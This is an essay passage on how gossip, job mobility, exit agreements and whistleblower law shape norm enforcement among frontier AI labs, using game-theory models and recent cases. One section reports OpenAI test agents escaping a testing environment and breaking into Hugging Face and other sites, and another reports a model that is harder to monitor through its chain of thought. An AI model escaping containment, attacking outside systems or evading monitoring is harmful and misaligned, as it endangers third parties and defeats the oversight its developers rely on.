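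Gossip also changes the network it travels through. Shaw, Tsvetkova and Daneshvar (2010), in *The effect of gossip on social networks*, assumed that when two people gossip about a third, they grow closer to each other and more distant from that person. In their simulations, gossip that stayed among three people broke up the trio, but gossip that spread through large, dense clusters strengthened them. By this logic, the tight group of early Google Brain and OpenAI colleagues could gossip a great deal and stay together, while a researcher who knows only two people at another lab might lose one of those ties through gossip.

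### Why a large community has to talk

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows how a community could sustain cooperation without gossip. In its model, people keep changing partners and know only their own experience. Everyone starts by cooperating, but anyone who meets a cheat cheats from then on. One act of cheating then spreads from partner to partner until it comes back to hurt the person who started it. If people are patient enough, that prospect keeps everyone honest.

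The number of people who have turned to cheating can at most double in each round, so cheating would need at least 15 rounds to spread to all 20,900 researchers and engineers in Zeki's count. Its spread also punishes the innocent along with the guilty.

Wolitzky considers Kandori's result too optimistic for large groups. Wolitzky and Takuo Sugaya showed that if each person has a small, fixed chance of being someone who always cheats, cooperation collapses almost completely in a large enough population, however patient people are. The community already expects some cheats and cannot tell when there is one more, so an ordinary member who starts cheating suffers little for it.

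Recognising people does not solve the problem by itself, because each meeting reveals only one fact about one person. Keeping track of N people takes on the order of N meetings, by which time a punishment is too distant to deter anyone. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that the problem is solved if partners can tell each other what they think of everybody else, since one conversation then conveys information about the whole community.

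Let N be the number of people and δ their patience, the weight they put on the next period compared with this one. Cooperation fails without gossip when (1 − δ)N is large, but is possible with gossip when (1 − δ) log N is small. For 20,900 people and δ = 0.99, (1 − δ)N is 209 and (1 − δ) log N is about 0.1. These are not exact thresholds, but 209 is large enough that a community of this size needs gossip to cooperate, and 0.1 is small enough that gossip could in principle be sufficient.

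Kandori also examined communities in which each person carries a label, such as a reputation, that new partners can see. Wolitzky surveys later work on what the label must contain. If it records only a person's own actions, someone who refused to cooperate with a known cheat looks the same as someone who cheated an honest partner, so people who enforce the norm damage their own reputations. In versions of the prisoner's dilemma where cheating is most tempting against an honest partner, this confusion rules out stable cooperation. A label that also records how the other side behaved removes the confusion.

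Wolitzky points to a simpler remedy, which is to let people punish offenders by refusing to deal with them. Nobody mistakes such a refusal for an attempt to exploit someone, so even a crude record of past behavior is enough. The most common sanctions available to AI researchers, such as turning down a job offer or resigning, are of this kind. A lab that retaliated against a rival by withholding a safety finding would be harder to judge, because outsiders who had not followed the quarrel would not know why it withheld the finding.

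### When the offender moves on

A worked example with invented numbers shows how job-changing can first help a norm and then destroy it. Someone considers breaking a norm once for a gain of g. With probability q, the news gets out and the offender's partners withdraw cooperation worth v in every later period. In each period, the offender also has a chance m of moving to new partners. We assume for now that the new partners don't learn of the offense.

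After t periods the punishment is still running with probability (1 − m)^t, and the offender gives that period a weight of δ^t. Adding up all later periods gives the expected cost of breaking the norm, and the norm holds if the gain is no larger:

g ≤ q · v · δ(1 − m) / (1 − δ(1 − m))

When q = 1 and m = 0, this is the standard condition for two partners who deal with each other indefinitely. The table uses g = 3, v = 1 and δ = 0.9.

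| Chance of moving each period (m) | Chance that news spreads (q) | What a move does to the record | Expected cost of a breach | Does the norm hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | No moves | 1.8 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | Wipes it | 3.4 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 1 | Wipes it | 1.7 | No |
| 0.3 | 1 | Leaves it intact | 9 | Yes |

When nobody changes jobs, news of a breach usually stays inside the lab. Some movement creates contacts through which the news can spread, and the norm begins to hold. With more movement, everybody hears the news, but offenders leave before they are penalized much. If offenders' records follow them to their next lab, the same high rate of movement does no harm, and the expected penalty for a breach is five times what it was.

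The result therefore depends on whether people's reputations follow them when they change jobs. If moving erases a person's record, the norm in this example fails once m exceeds one in six, even when news spreads perfectly. At m = 0.3, the norm would hold again if the record survived at least 45 per cent of moves, so records need to be fairly reliable but not perfect.

Slow news has much the same effect as a poor memory. Raub and Weesie (1990) compared groups in which people know only how partners treated them with groups in which everyone immediately learns how partners treated others. Raub, Frey and Buskens (2014) describe this as probably the first model of its kind in game theory. Raub and Weesie also considered news that arrives late, and found that longer delays make cooperation harder. In the second row of the table, a one-period delay would cut the expected cost from 3.4 to 2.8, and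 the norm would fail.

In the example, mobility affects norms on people and norms on companies differently. An offender's chance of escape depends on their own chance of moving, while the chance that news spreads depends on how much everybody else moves. A researcher can leave a bad reputation behind by changing employers, but a lab cannot, and stories about it spread as its staff come and go. With q = 0.8 and m = 0, a lab's expected loss from a breach is 7.2, more than twice that of a researcher with a one-in-ten chance of moving. In theory, then, mobility should strengthen norms on labs more than norms on the people who work in them.

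That advantage weakens if the executives who made a bad decision leave the company, because the penalty then falls on their successors. It also weakens as people forget the story or are replaced by newcomers who never heard it and so can't hold it against the lab. At recent growth rates, about half or more of the research staff at OpenAI and Anthropic arrived within the past year.

### Cheats who can start afresh

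In the table people move by chance, but a cheat can also leave on purpose. The economists Parikshit Ghosh and Debraj Ray analysed a community where anyone can leave a partner at will and find a new one who knows nothing about the past. Their 1995 paper, *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows* (published as an article in 1996), found that cooperation can survive if every relationship begins with a testing phase. A cheat who leaves is then punished by having to go through the test again.

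Suppose honest partners earn 1 per period and a cheat earns 4 once, so that the gain from cheating is 3 and δ is 0.9, as before. Staying honest in an established relationship is worth 10 in total. If new partners trusted each other at once, a cheat could take 4, leave, and start again with an expected 9, for a total of 13. If new partners don't cooperate for the first four periods, a fresh start is worth only 6.6, or 5.9 when discounted back to the time of cheating. Cheating then yields 9.9 in total, so the norm holds, but it would fail if the delay were only three periods.

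This arrangement also hurts honest people, because they too have to start at the bottom. If relationships also end for innocent reasons, with probability 0.1 per period, the test must last six periods, and a new relationship is worth only 2.8 at the start. At a probability of 0.3, no test is long enough, because people expect to leave so soon that they gain more by cheating than they would lose even if they forfeited the entire value of their current relationship.

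Cooperation also depends on how quickly people can find new partners. In Ghosh and Ray (2023), *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, a restatement of the theory, a delay between partners can take the place of a slow start. The shorter the delay, the less cooperation it can support, and with no delay it supports none. The most sought-after AI researchers probably face almost no delay, since rival labs compete to hire them. For such people, only a slow start or a reputation that follows them can sustain cooperation.

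A slow start is hard to keep up, however, because each new pair of partners would rather skip it. A lab that has just won a bidding war for a researcher wants that researcher working on its best model immediately, and leaves caution to other labs. If every lab reasons like this, the slow start disappears and cheats can move between labs freely.

Ghosh and Ray answer that some people are short-sighted and will always cheat. Nobody can tell at first who they are, so each pair has an interest in starting with small stakes. An otherwise honest community therefore benefits from having some cheaters, as long as there are enough to make everyone careful.

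People may be able to edit their portable records. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025) studies a large population in which players can delete entries about their past conduct before they meet a new partner. A player can always present yesterday's record again, so their prospects never have to get worse. Players therefore have reason to cooperate only when doing so improves their prospects, which cannot improve without limit. Over a long enough career, the periods in which they have reason to cooperate become a negligible share. Letting players add false entries has the same effect if observers sometimes misread what a player did.

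Researchers can edit their CVs and labs can edit their accounts of their safety work, but neither can easily edit gossip, because it comes from other people. What former colleagues say about a researcher is more useful for enforcing norms than what the researcher says, even though it is less complete.

All these models take the pattern of ties as given or random. In Vega-Redondo (2006), *Building up social capital in a changing world*, people form and drop links as the rewards from each relationship change at random. They hear about one another's conduct and about possible new partners through their links. The society keeps a dense network, and the high rewards that come with it, only if the rewards from each relationship don't change too rapidly. As these changes speed up, the network becomes more cohesive, and its effect on people's incentives keeps it from collapsing suddenly.

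The three founders of Thinking Machines who went back to OpenAI together may have been responding to upheaval by staying with people they already trusted. They may equally have received one good offer. If Vega-Redondo is right, heavy turnover would leave the labs with small groups of old colleagues who keep good track of one another, and weaker ties among everyone else.

### Gossip in the laboratory

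Experiments broadly support the idea that gossip changes behaviour. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Michael Schultz (2014) had 216 people play a game in which group members decided how much money to put into a common pot. Players joined a new group after each round. They contributed more when they could send word about former partners to those partners' next group, and that group could exclude someone because of it. Players who had been excluded went on to give about as much as everyone else. Joining a new group is a little like changing jobs, but the experimenters delivered every message to the right people at the right time, so in effect a player's reputation always followed them.

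Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues tested Raub and Weesie's model in *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation* and got a less favourable result. They had 156 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in groups of six. Some players learned only how their own games had gone, while others also learned how their partners had treated the rest of the group. The extra information did not make people cooperate more. The results may differ because Feinberg and colleagues let players exclude an offender, which punishes that person alone. A player who can respond only by cheating the offender in turn may prefer to let the matter go.

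Reputation also seems to be a weaker force than an ongoing relationship. *Giving Gossips Their Due* describes an experiment, published in 2004, in which buyers received accurate information about how trustworthy sellers had been. Buyers trusted more and sellers behaved better than in a market without this information, but trust and behavior were better still among people who kept dealing with the same partner. When researchers change labs, they replace long relationships with reputations. Even if a researcher's reputation at the new lab is accurate, the community may have less cooperation than if the researcher had stayed.

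People may also trust gossip more than they should. Ralf Sommerfeld and colleagues (2007) had students read gossip about another player before deciding whether to give that player money. Live Science reported in *Study: Gossip Trumps Truth* that the gossip influenced students even when it contradicted what they could see for themselves. This makes gossip a powerful sanction, but it also means a false story can do nearly as much damage as a true one.

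### How accurate is the verdict?

In *Ironic effects of prosocial gossip in driving inaccurate social perceptions*, Grayson, Feinberg and colleagues accept that gossip makes people more cooperative in economic games, but link it to cynicism and mistaken beliefs about others. A community could therefore behave better than its members think. Among AI labs, that mistake would be harmful because a lab that wrongly believes its rivals are cutting corners has a reason to do the same.

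Ronald Burt and Marc Knez (1995) found a related pattern outside the laboratory, in the working relationships of a sample of senior managers. Managers trusted people they were close to, and having contacts in common strengthened that trust. Between people who were not close, common contacts made distrust more likely. Burt and Knez concluded that gossip makes people more certain of the trust or distrust they already feel towards each other.

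Job-changing may not help labs judge one another fairly. Moves between labs produce many weak relationships with plenty of common acquaintances, and Burt and Knez found that third parties increase distrust in such relationships. People who barely know a lab may believe false accusations against it, and a researcher who left on good terms may defend it even when an accusation is true.

Repetition makes the problem worse. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival lab skipped its tests, then hears a story that is three times as likely to circulate if the lab did skip them. The probability should rise to 25 per cent. Three such reports would raise it to 75 per cent if they were independent, but if three friends all heard the story from the same person, it should stay at 25 per cent. The close friends Granovetter describes, who hear each rumour two or three times, are most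 likely to mistake repeats for independent reports. The closed circles that are best at punishing offenders are therefore also prone to punishing people on too little evidence.

False accusations harm the innocent and also weaken the reason to obey the norm, since people who may be punished anyway have less to lose by breaching it. Whether the norm holds then depends roughly on the difference between the chance of punishment for the guilty and the chance for the innocent. In the second row of the table, gossip reached an offender's partners 80 per cent of the time and the norm narrowly held. If gossip also led to an innocent person being punished 10 per cent of the time, the expected loss from a breach would fall from 3.4 to just under 3, and the norm would fail.

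## What do researchers learn about rival labs, and what stops them passing it on?

People can use gossip to punish a lab only for conduct that somebody has noticed and is willing to mention. Hardly anyone has publicly described what people at the frontier labs tell one another in private. The fullest description is Buck Shlegeris's blog post *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (May 2026). Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, and he frequently talks to researchers at the labs. The post is one well-placed person's account, and its numbers are guesses.

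### A well-connected outsider's account

Shlegeris thinks a job at a frontier lab, with the private information that comes with it, would be about as useful for making AI go well as knowing now everything he will know as an outsider in 2.5 months, including rumours. The median answer from lab employees he asked was similar, though he would like somebody to run a proper survey.

The figure is small partly because Shlegeris already hears so much gossip. Someone who knew nobody at the labs would presumably gain more from a job there. The 2.5 months therefore measure what a job would add to the gossip, and the gossip could be worth more or less than that.

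Researchers whom Shlegeris knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employer would approve of, while other researchers occasionally volunteer what look like leaks of important commercial secrets. This weakens the hope that the network will expose broken safety promises, because the people best placed to notice them are also the most discreet. But many of them want him to be well informed, and they tell him a fair amount that is neither widely known nor commercially important.

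Gossip also travels between labs. Shlegeris often gets "great gossip" about one company from friends at another, since some labs are good at tracking rumours about their competitors. Employees mainly see their own company's secrets, and not all of those, because labs practise some compartmentalisation, limiting each employee to the information their work requires. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee's knowledge is more than halfway from that of an outsider like him to that of the chief executive. A lab could still have a breach that most of its own engineers never hear about.

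Shlegeris considers knowledge of a lab's safety work the most important kind of inside knowledge, including how the lab trains its models to behave, what goes wrong, how the organisation works and which people in it are trustworthy. He ranks the abilities of unreleased models second. OpenAI finished the main training run of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months. Competition has since pushed companies to release models sooner. He puts techniques last, because few of the secret ones have mattered for safety and people can learn much about training from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

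He expects this openness to end if one lab pulls far ahead, perhaps because its AI systems are speeding up its research. That lab would have less need to release its best models, and "gossip might dry up". Being two months behind would then hurt outsiders much more than it does now, and they might learn of a decision only after it had become irreversible.

Readers raised several objections to Shlegeris's post. One thought he underrated insiders, who discuss promising ideas years before their lab knows whether they will work. The same reader's understanding was that far more secrets pass between labs than from labs to the open-source world. If so, mobility spreads techniques much as its critics say, but this is hard to reconcile with Shlegeris's impression that labs share few secrets that are not already public. Another reader pointed out that employees can run their own experiments, which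 teaches them more than reading other people's results. A further comment was that employees may also be worse informed in some ways, because people who are sure their lab has the answer ignore outside research. Someone else asked why labs guard their alignment techniques (methods for making models behave as intended) when the moral case for publishing those is stronger than for publishing anything else. A commenter replied that the techniques are already fairly open.

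Most of this discussion is about research rather than misconduct, and the 2.5-month estimate does not extend to misconduct. The crystal ball shows only what will eventually leak or be published, so it would never show a breach that stays hidden permanently, however large n was.

### What an outsider can check

The subjects people gossip about differ in how easily a listener can find out whether a story is true.

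| Subject | How an outsider could check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased capabilities | Wait for the release | The wait can last months |
| Techniques | Try them, or study open-weight models | A failed attempt may only mean that a detail was missing |
| Safety practice | Read the lab's published reports, or ask an outside evaluator | A rushed test may look the same on paper as a careful one |
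| Culture | Compare accounts from several current and former staff | Unhappy people are more likely to leave and to talk |
| Trustworthiness of leaders | Compare their promises with what they did later | The decision that matters most may come only once |

Rumours about capabilities and techniques are the easiest to check but the least useful for enforcing norms. Ties between labs add most at the bottom of the table, on whether people inside a lab can be trusted. Shlegeris notes that this is very hard to judge from outside, though it isn't secret, and having worked for someone is a good way to judge it. But two people who worked for the same executive can come to opposite conclusions, and someone at another lab who hears both has little basis for choosing between them except which one is a friend.

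### Breaches that stayed hidden

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch et al. (2026), says OpenAI disclosed this only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. California has since sued. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, although OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

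If the allegation is right, OpenAI broke a safety commitment, and its many former employees at other labs could not have known. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face, so its staff would have had nothing to tell friends at other labs before then. But the state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaping agents in the preceding weeks.

In another incident, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. This is a better test of the network because people at OpenAI did know about it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, writes that the company reportedly knew for months and disclosed the incident only after independent researchers had revealed it. Koch puts the delay at weeks. Either delay would have been long enough for the news to reach a rival lab through social contact, but neither account credits a rival's staff or a former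 employee with revealing it.

Koch lists an Australian Medicare site and US government agency websites among the other targets. By early October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to misbehaviour by its agents. The Attorney General says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but has refused to give details of every incident.

OpenAI is at the centre of the personnel network, so these results count against the idea that ties between labs expose breaches. They do not show that nobody outside OpenAI had heard the wiki story. A researcher at Anthropic who had heard it privately would have had little reason to say so afterwards, and might have got a friend into trouble by doing so. But a story that only a few friends know does a lab little harm. After the hack became public, employees of leading AI companies signed the "pacing the frontier"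 petition, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The ties may be more useful to employees for organising a response to public facts than for uncovering hidden ones.

### What former staff have revealed

People who leave labs have mostly complained about culture. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, left in May 2024 and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, as Windows Central reported. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, replied publicly, which Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) treats as a result of Leike's criticism. Three months later Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company was increasingly marginalising the people who worked on the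 dangers of human-level AI. The same article notes that leading researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought those dangers overhyped, so some of the field would have been unconcerned even if they had believed his account.

The clearest exposure of a broken commitment concerned OpenAI's 2023 promise to give Leike's team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. After Leike left, people who knew the team's work told Fortune that it had never received anything close to that much. No outsider could have discovered this without them, because a lab's internal allocation of computing power leaves no public trace. It is not known whether rival labs heard about it before Fortune did.

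A more recent leak shows that exposure can also make a norm harder to agree on. AI companies monitor their models partly by reading the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information published an article about a secret technique in OpenAI's Astra model and the worry that it made the model harder to monitor. Nobody has publicly identified the source. Three OpenAI researchers who were trying to get several companies to agree on limits to such designs deny it was them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say the article undermined their work. Companies negotiating a norm in private have to tell one another things they would not tell the public, and a leak makes them less willing to do so.

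According to Koch, OpenAI also acknowledges in its own paper on GPT-6 Astra that the model is harder to monitor, so the leak was not the only source for this fact. Labs sometimes formally disclose information that would otherwise spread through gossip.

### OpenAI's exit terms

In the week that Leike and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI, observers noticed how little most departing staff said about their reasons. On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that one reason was a non-disparagement clause, which OpenAI asked people to sign when they left and which barred them from criticising the company. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Piper wrote that the ban lasted for life and that even acknowledging its existence broke it. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then spoke, could lose all their vested equity (the shares they had already earned), which was probably worth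 millions of dollars.

Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reports that Altman also said he had been unaware of the provision. Piper then reported that Altman's signature was on documents that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company was releasing most of them from the non-disparagement clause.

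Press coverage led OpenAI to change its policy nine days after Leike left. Kokotajlo had already refused to sign the company's terms, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes his decision as a gamble with nearly $2 million. The law gave him little help. Everyone who had signed knew the terms, and some of them presumably worked at rival labs by then, but the public learned of the terms only when a reporter saw the documents.

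Keeping the clause secret did as much damage as the clause itself. Suppose ten people leave a lab that has broken a commitment, and each has a 30 per cent chance of saying so in public. The chance that all ten stay silent is only about 3 per cent, so outsiders could reasonably take silence as a sign that nothing was wrong. If nine of them have signed a ban on criticism, the chance that nobody speaks up rises to 70 per cent. Silence is then very weak evidence, but outsiders who don't know about the ban will still find it reassuring.

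The same problem makes it hard to know how completely OpenAI ended the practice. Bloomberg reported that the company had released a "majority" of former employees, but anyone it had not released could not have said so without breaking the original terms.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. TIME reported that eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and that six stayed anonymous. They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to withhold information about risks, and that confidentiality agreements prevent the people who know about those risks from talking. Ordinary whistleblower laws were of little use to them because those laws mainly protect reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal.

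*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked companies to stop using agreements that bar criticism about risks, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It accepted that staff should protect trade secrets when they criticise a company openly, but asked companies not to punish people who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after the other routes had failed.

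Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying* complained that the letter's signers accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. The signers had already said in the letter that they could not give details because of the agreements they were protesting. That may well be true, but readers still can't tell whether someone has a specific breach to report or a general feeling of unease.

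### What the law protects

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a suspected violation of law to the government or to somebody with authority inside the company. SB 53, the state law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, extended this protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee who reasonably believes the company has broken its own framework can report that to the state's attorney general and is protected against retaliation. The same applies to reports about misleading statements on catastrophic risk and about serious incidents that the company fails to report within 15 days. Promises that would otherwise be enforced only informally therefore have some legal support.

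A narrower group, the employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report dangers that break no law. The danger must be catastrophic, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, whereas New York's existing law covers significant harm to even one person. It is also unclear who belongs to this group. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

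Large developers also have to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025), the company must give the person who made a report monthly updates and send its officers and directors quarterly summaries of reports. This channel could matter more than the route to the attorney general, because the people who make the company's decisions would learn of a breach through it.

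These protections don't cover outside evaluators or contractors, although labs often hire contractors to probe models for dangerous behaviour. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) described covering contractors as a trade-off, because wider coverage may increase accountability but requires companies to build more reporting channels. The definition of a large developer is also narrow. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only one company, OpenAI, that publicly met the thresholds for both computing power and revenue.

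The limit on legal protection that matters most for ties between labs is who receives the report. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, whom Nolan quotes, says that California protects disclosures to the government, to law enforcement or inside the company, but not to the press or private third parties. An OpenAI engineer who reports a skipped test to the attorney general is therefore protected, but would have no protection for telling a former colleague at Anthropic. Bullock thinks this limit is probably right. It means the law encourages a form of enforcement that hardly depends on ties between labs.

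Federal law offers even less protection, generally covering private-sector employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Grassley and a Democratic colleague proposed nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it is unclear whether any existing law would have protected an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack and warned a government body. In August 2026 they were still urging Congress to act.

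Better law might bring more reports. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They recommend paying whistleblowers, protecting them, letting them report anonymously, and advising them before they decide whether to report. But all their cases are of people who spoke up, so the study cannot show directly what would have persuaded those who kept quiet.

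### Shares, future jobs and families

Current employees have more to lose than the vested shares that OpenAI threatened to take back in 2024. Companies usually grant shares that vest in instalments over several years, and an employee who leaves or is fired forfeits the unvested ones, even without a secret clause or a threat. An engineer with $4 million of shares that vest evenly over four years would still have $3 million unvested after one year. If giving a warning carried a 10 per cent risk of dismissal, the engineer's expected loss would be $300,000 in shares alone.

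California can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, which will not deter a business with more than $500 million in revenue. An employee can also sue for damages, and SB 53 makes it easier to win by shifting the burden of proof to the employer. But suing takes time and money, and it helps only people whose disclosure the law covers.

A lawsuit also does little to repair a career. A rival lab may welcome news of a competitor's misconduct but still hesitate to hire the person who revealed it, because that person might do it again. If labs think this way, a reputation for talking spreads through the network as easily as a reputation for cutting corners.

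Family ties also discourage disclosure. The Institute for Law & AI observes that in the San Francisco Bay Area both spouses often work in the AI industry, and SB 53 does not protect relatives from retaliation. Spouses who work at different labs can easily share gossip about their employers, but a disclosure by one can put both careers at risk.

The risk of losing money doesn't stop everyone from speaking. Kokotajlo was willing to give up a fortune, and some researchers have already earned enough to take the risk. There is therefore reason to expect some disclosures, probably from people who have strong convictions or are about to leave anyway.

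### Three dismissals in October 2026

Dismissals can discourage people from speaking even when outsiders cannot establish the reason for them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* discusses Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of being fired by OpenAI in 2024 after sending the board a memo about security. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had recently objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection or her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

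The three dismissals that the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October are more relevant to talk between labs, because two of the people had jobs that required it. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team. All three were also unusually well connected. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Balesni had helped found the evaluation group Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. Before joining OpenAI, the three had started a paper on monitoring AI reasoning with researchers from across the industry.

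Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. Balesni says he was accused of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", and denies sharing any company secrets. Wang was told the reason was access to an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she reported within minutes.

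OpenAI disputes this version. It told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. It also said that it had not fired them for raising concerns, and that it agreed with the recommendations in their letter. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company could have good reason to protect. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company has not disclosed its specific reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which account is right.

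Other employees are affected no matter who is right. Korbak and colleagues argue that if conduct that was normal one month is grounds for dismissal the next, everyone has to guess what is allowed. People can end up saying less under a vague rule than under a strict one, because cautious employees avoid anything that might be forbidden. Employees with the most contacts at other labs and safety groups now have the most reason to cut back on using those contacts.

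### Does protecting techniques also hide misconduct?

Reporting a lab's misconduct need not reveal its trade secrets. Telling a regulator that a lab published a safety test it never finished wouldn't help a competitor build a better model. Other reports are harder to make without revealing a secret. To explain why Astra is difficult to monitor, an employee might have to describe the design that causes the difficulty, and a rival would pay well for that description. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats trade secrecy as a possible obstacle to disclosure and suggests whistleblowing as one way around it.

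*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how countries could check one another's compliance with a treaty, suggests that the parties agree in advance on what staff may disclose. Staff could describe a suspected violation in general terms and say where an investigator should look, but could not hand over models, data or code except through technology that keeps them confidential. Most reports that a lab had ignored its own safety framework would fit within those limits.

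At present the employer usually decides what counts as confidential. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and checked with his managers as he went, and OpenAI dismissed him anyway. Employees who saw that happen are likely to withhold more than their contracts require. If Shlegeris's experience is typical, safety researchers were already the most careful about what they told outsiders, while some of their colleagues let valuable techniques slip. Confidentiality observed in this way would conceal misconduct better than it would protect the techniques it is meant to cover.

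## Do people or labs pay a price when the community disapproves?

Some accusations become known despite contracts and the fear of dismissal. Ellickson's second requirement is that the people who hear them can punish whoever is to blame. Researchers rely on other labs for their next job, so labs could punish a researcher by refusing to hire them. Labs also rely on researchers, who could punish a lab by refusing to join, resigning or no longer cooperating.

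### A disputed dismissal

On 14 January 2026 Mira Murati announced that Thinking Machines Lab had "parted ways" with Barret Zoph, its co-founder and chief technology officer. About an hour later, as The Information reported, OpenAI announced that it had hired Zoph and two colleagues, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. Murati had reportedly told staff that the company fired Zoph for "unethical conduct". Kahn and Goldman quote a memo in which Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday he was considering leaving, and that Murati fired him on the Wednesday. Simo mentioned the reports of an ethical problem and wrote, "We do not share these concerns."

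Zoph disputes the allegation. The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague* reports that he told the Wall Street Journal that Thinking Machines dismissed him only after learning he would leave. He said the company never gave him unethical conduct as a reason and called any suggestion otherwise "false and defamatory". Accounts of the alleged conduct also vary. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings back three top researchers from Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines* reports that one source told Wired that Zoph had passed confidential information to competitors. The commentator M.G. Siegler guessed that this could mean little more than letting OpenAI know he was willing to move. Outsiders can't tell whether Zoph did anything wrong, so his case doesn't show that a known breach went unpunished.

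It is still useful evidence of how a lab responds to an accusation against someone it wants. OpenAI had been working on the hire for several weeks, and it went ahead and had Metz and Schoenholz report to Zoph. A former OpenAI researcher suggested to Kahn and Goldman that Simo also saw a chance to hurt Thinking Machines' fundraising, because investors dislike seeing founders leave. If so, OpenAI had two reasons to ignore the accusation. Carl, in Karlan's model of informal loans, had to choose between two friends, but a lab that would be glad to see the accuser fail has no friendship with the accuser to lose.

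Fortune (2026) reported that Zoph left OpenAI again in June, after five months. Axios called the departure unexplained and reminded readers of the "alleged misconduct" from January. In August he joined Google DeepMind as vice president of research. Neither *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* (Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat, 2026) nor The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* mentioned the allegation. Metz changed employers too, joining Meta, according to Axios.

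Two of the leading labs hired Zoph despite an accusation from a former employer. The accusation may still have hurt him in ways that are hard to see, such as losing him a better offer elsewhere, since labs rarely disclose what they offer or to whom. He had worked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024 and at Google Brain for six years, so both labs could weigh Murati's account against their own experience of him. In a small community, such firsthand knowledge is a real protection against false accusations, but it does not stop a lab that believes an accusation from hiring the person anyway.

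### What happens to financial advisers

American financial advisers have to disclose customer complaints and disciplinary action on a public register, which also lists their past employers in the industry. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) uses the register to study how misconduct affects advisers' careers. It covers about 1.2 million people registered between 2005 and 2015. About 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, which includes unauthorised trading, misleading customers and fraud. The paper compares advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year, so that differences between employers or local job markets do not distort the results.

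A 2016 draft by Egan and colleagues gives the basic rates.

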